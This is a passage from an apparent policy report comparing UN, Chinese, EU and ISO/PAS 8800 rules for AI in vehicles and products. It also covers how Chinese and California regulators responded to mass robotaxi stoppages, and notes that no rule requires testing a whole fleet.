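| UN global regulation | No separate test | Simulation, track and road | Safety management and safety case | Yes, with reporting |
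| China's GB 44721-2026 | No separate test | Simulation, track and road | Company's safety capability and product safety file | Company must manage safety after release |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk AI in products | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Mainly under the product's own safety law | Conformity assessment | Yes |

Nolte and colleagues identify a weak link between ISO/PAS 8800, the AI standard, and the other safety standards. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that engineers have already analysed the dangers of the whole vehicle and set its safety requirements. Engineers are then supposed to connect those requirements to the AI, but the standard gives no specific method for doing so. A team could therefore test a network carefully against the wrong target, such as average detection rate, when the car's safety depends on the network's longest run of misses.

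The UN regulation of June 2026 has no single worldwide start date, because each country that accepts it must then bring it into its own law. China's industry ministry says that China led the drafting, and that the new Chinese standard is consistent with the UN text in its main requirements but more detailed. The standard takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The EU AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to separate vehicle law, but it applies more directly to products such as medical devices. The maker of an AI-controlled insulin pump, for example, would have to manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and monitor the pump after sale. These product duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but the EU has since moved to postpone them by a year.

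Nolte and colleagues also criticise the Act's definition of AI, which they think could cover any sufficiently complex program that follows fixed rules. ISO/PAS 8800 uses a narrower definition that depends on whether people have fully specified how the system reaches its results. So engineers may have to treat the same controller as AI under the Act and as ordinary software under ISO/PAS 8800.

### Regulators' responses to the stoppages

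China approved its standard on 30 July 2026, four months after about 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan. A version completed in June addressed the suspected cause. 数智研究社 reports that it required a car to respond reasonably using its own on-board system, without relying on remote staff, when communications were unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode reports that the published standard also covers remote assistance.

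Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told Xinhua that a level 4 car's emergency procedure should aim to stop it in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. Stopping in the middle of an elevated road, as some cars reportedly did in Wuhan, would not meet that aim. The standard also requires the car to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human driver. Officials will check the company's safety management and the product's safety file, and outside laboratories will test the vehicle.

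This could prevent much of the harm from a mass stoppage without a test of the whole fleet, because losing 100 connections at once matters much less if every car can leave the road on its own. But a test of one car may not show what happens when cars compete for space. In a district with 30 suitable places to stop, one car can easily find a place, but if 100 cars need one at the same time, 70 will have to go elsewhere or stay in traffic.

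California's regulator responded more narrowly. On 14 August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo to expand its paid driverless service to more of Northern and Southern California and to use a new vehicle, the Ojai. San Diego's transit agency had objected that stopped cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the San Francisco blackout. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the commission said this was not a valid ground for protest because its staff could decide only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met existing requirements. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was responsible for road safety, and a separate rule-making covered broader policy.

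The staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, its measures for limiting disruption and its communication with riders, and the staff found that the answer addressed their request. The decision reports no test of whether these arrangements would work in another blackout.

The division of responsibility also left a gap in timing. The DMV had approved the same expansion on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout, so it could not have taken the blackout into account. The California Public Utilities Commission reviewed the plan after the blackout but treated the cars' effect on other traffic as outside its task. The DMV could still act separately, but neither approval required Waymo to show that its fleet could cope with such a blackout.

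None of the rules compared here appears to require testing a whole fleet. A developer could include such a test in a safety case, and an assessor could ask for it, but the required tests cover a vehicle or product. California's August decision let Waymo expand without holding the kind of disaster exercise that San Francisco's transport agency has proposed.
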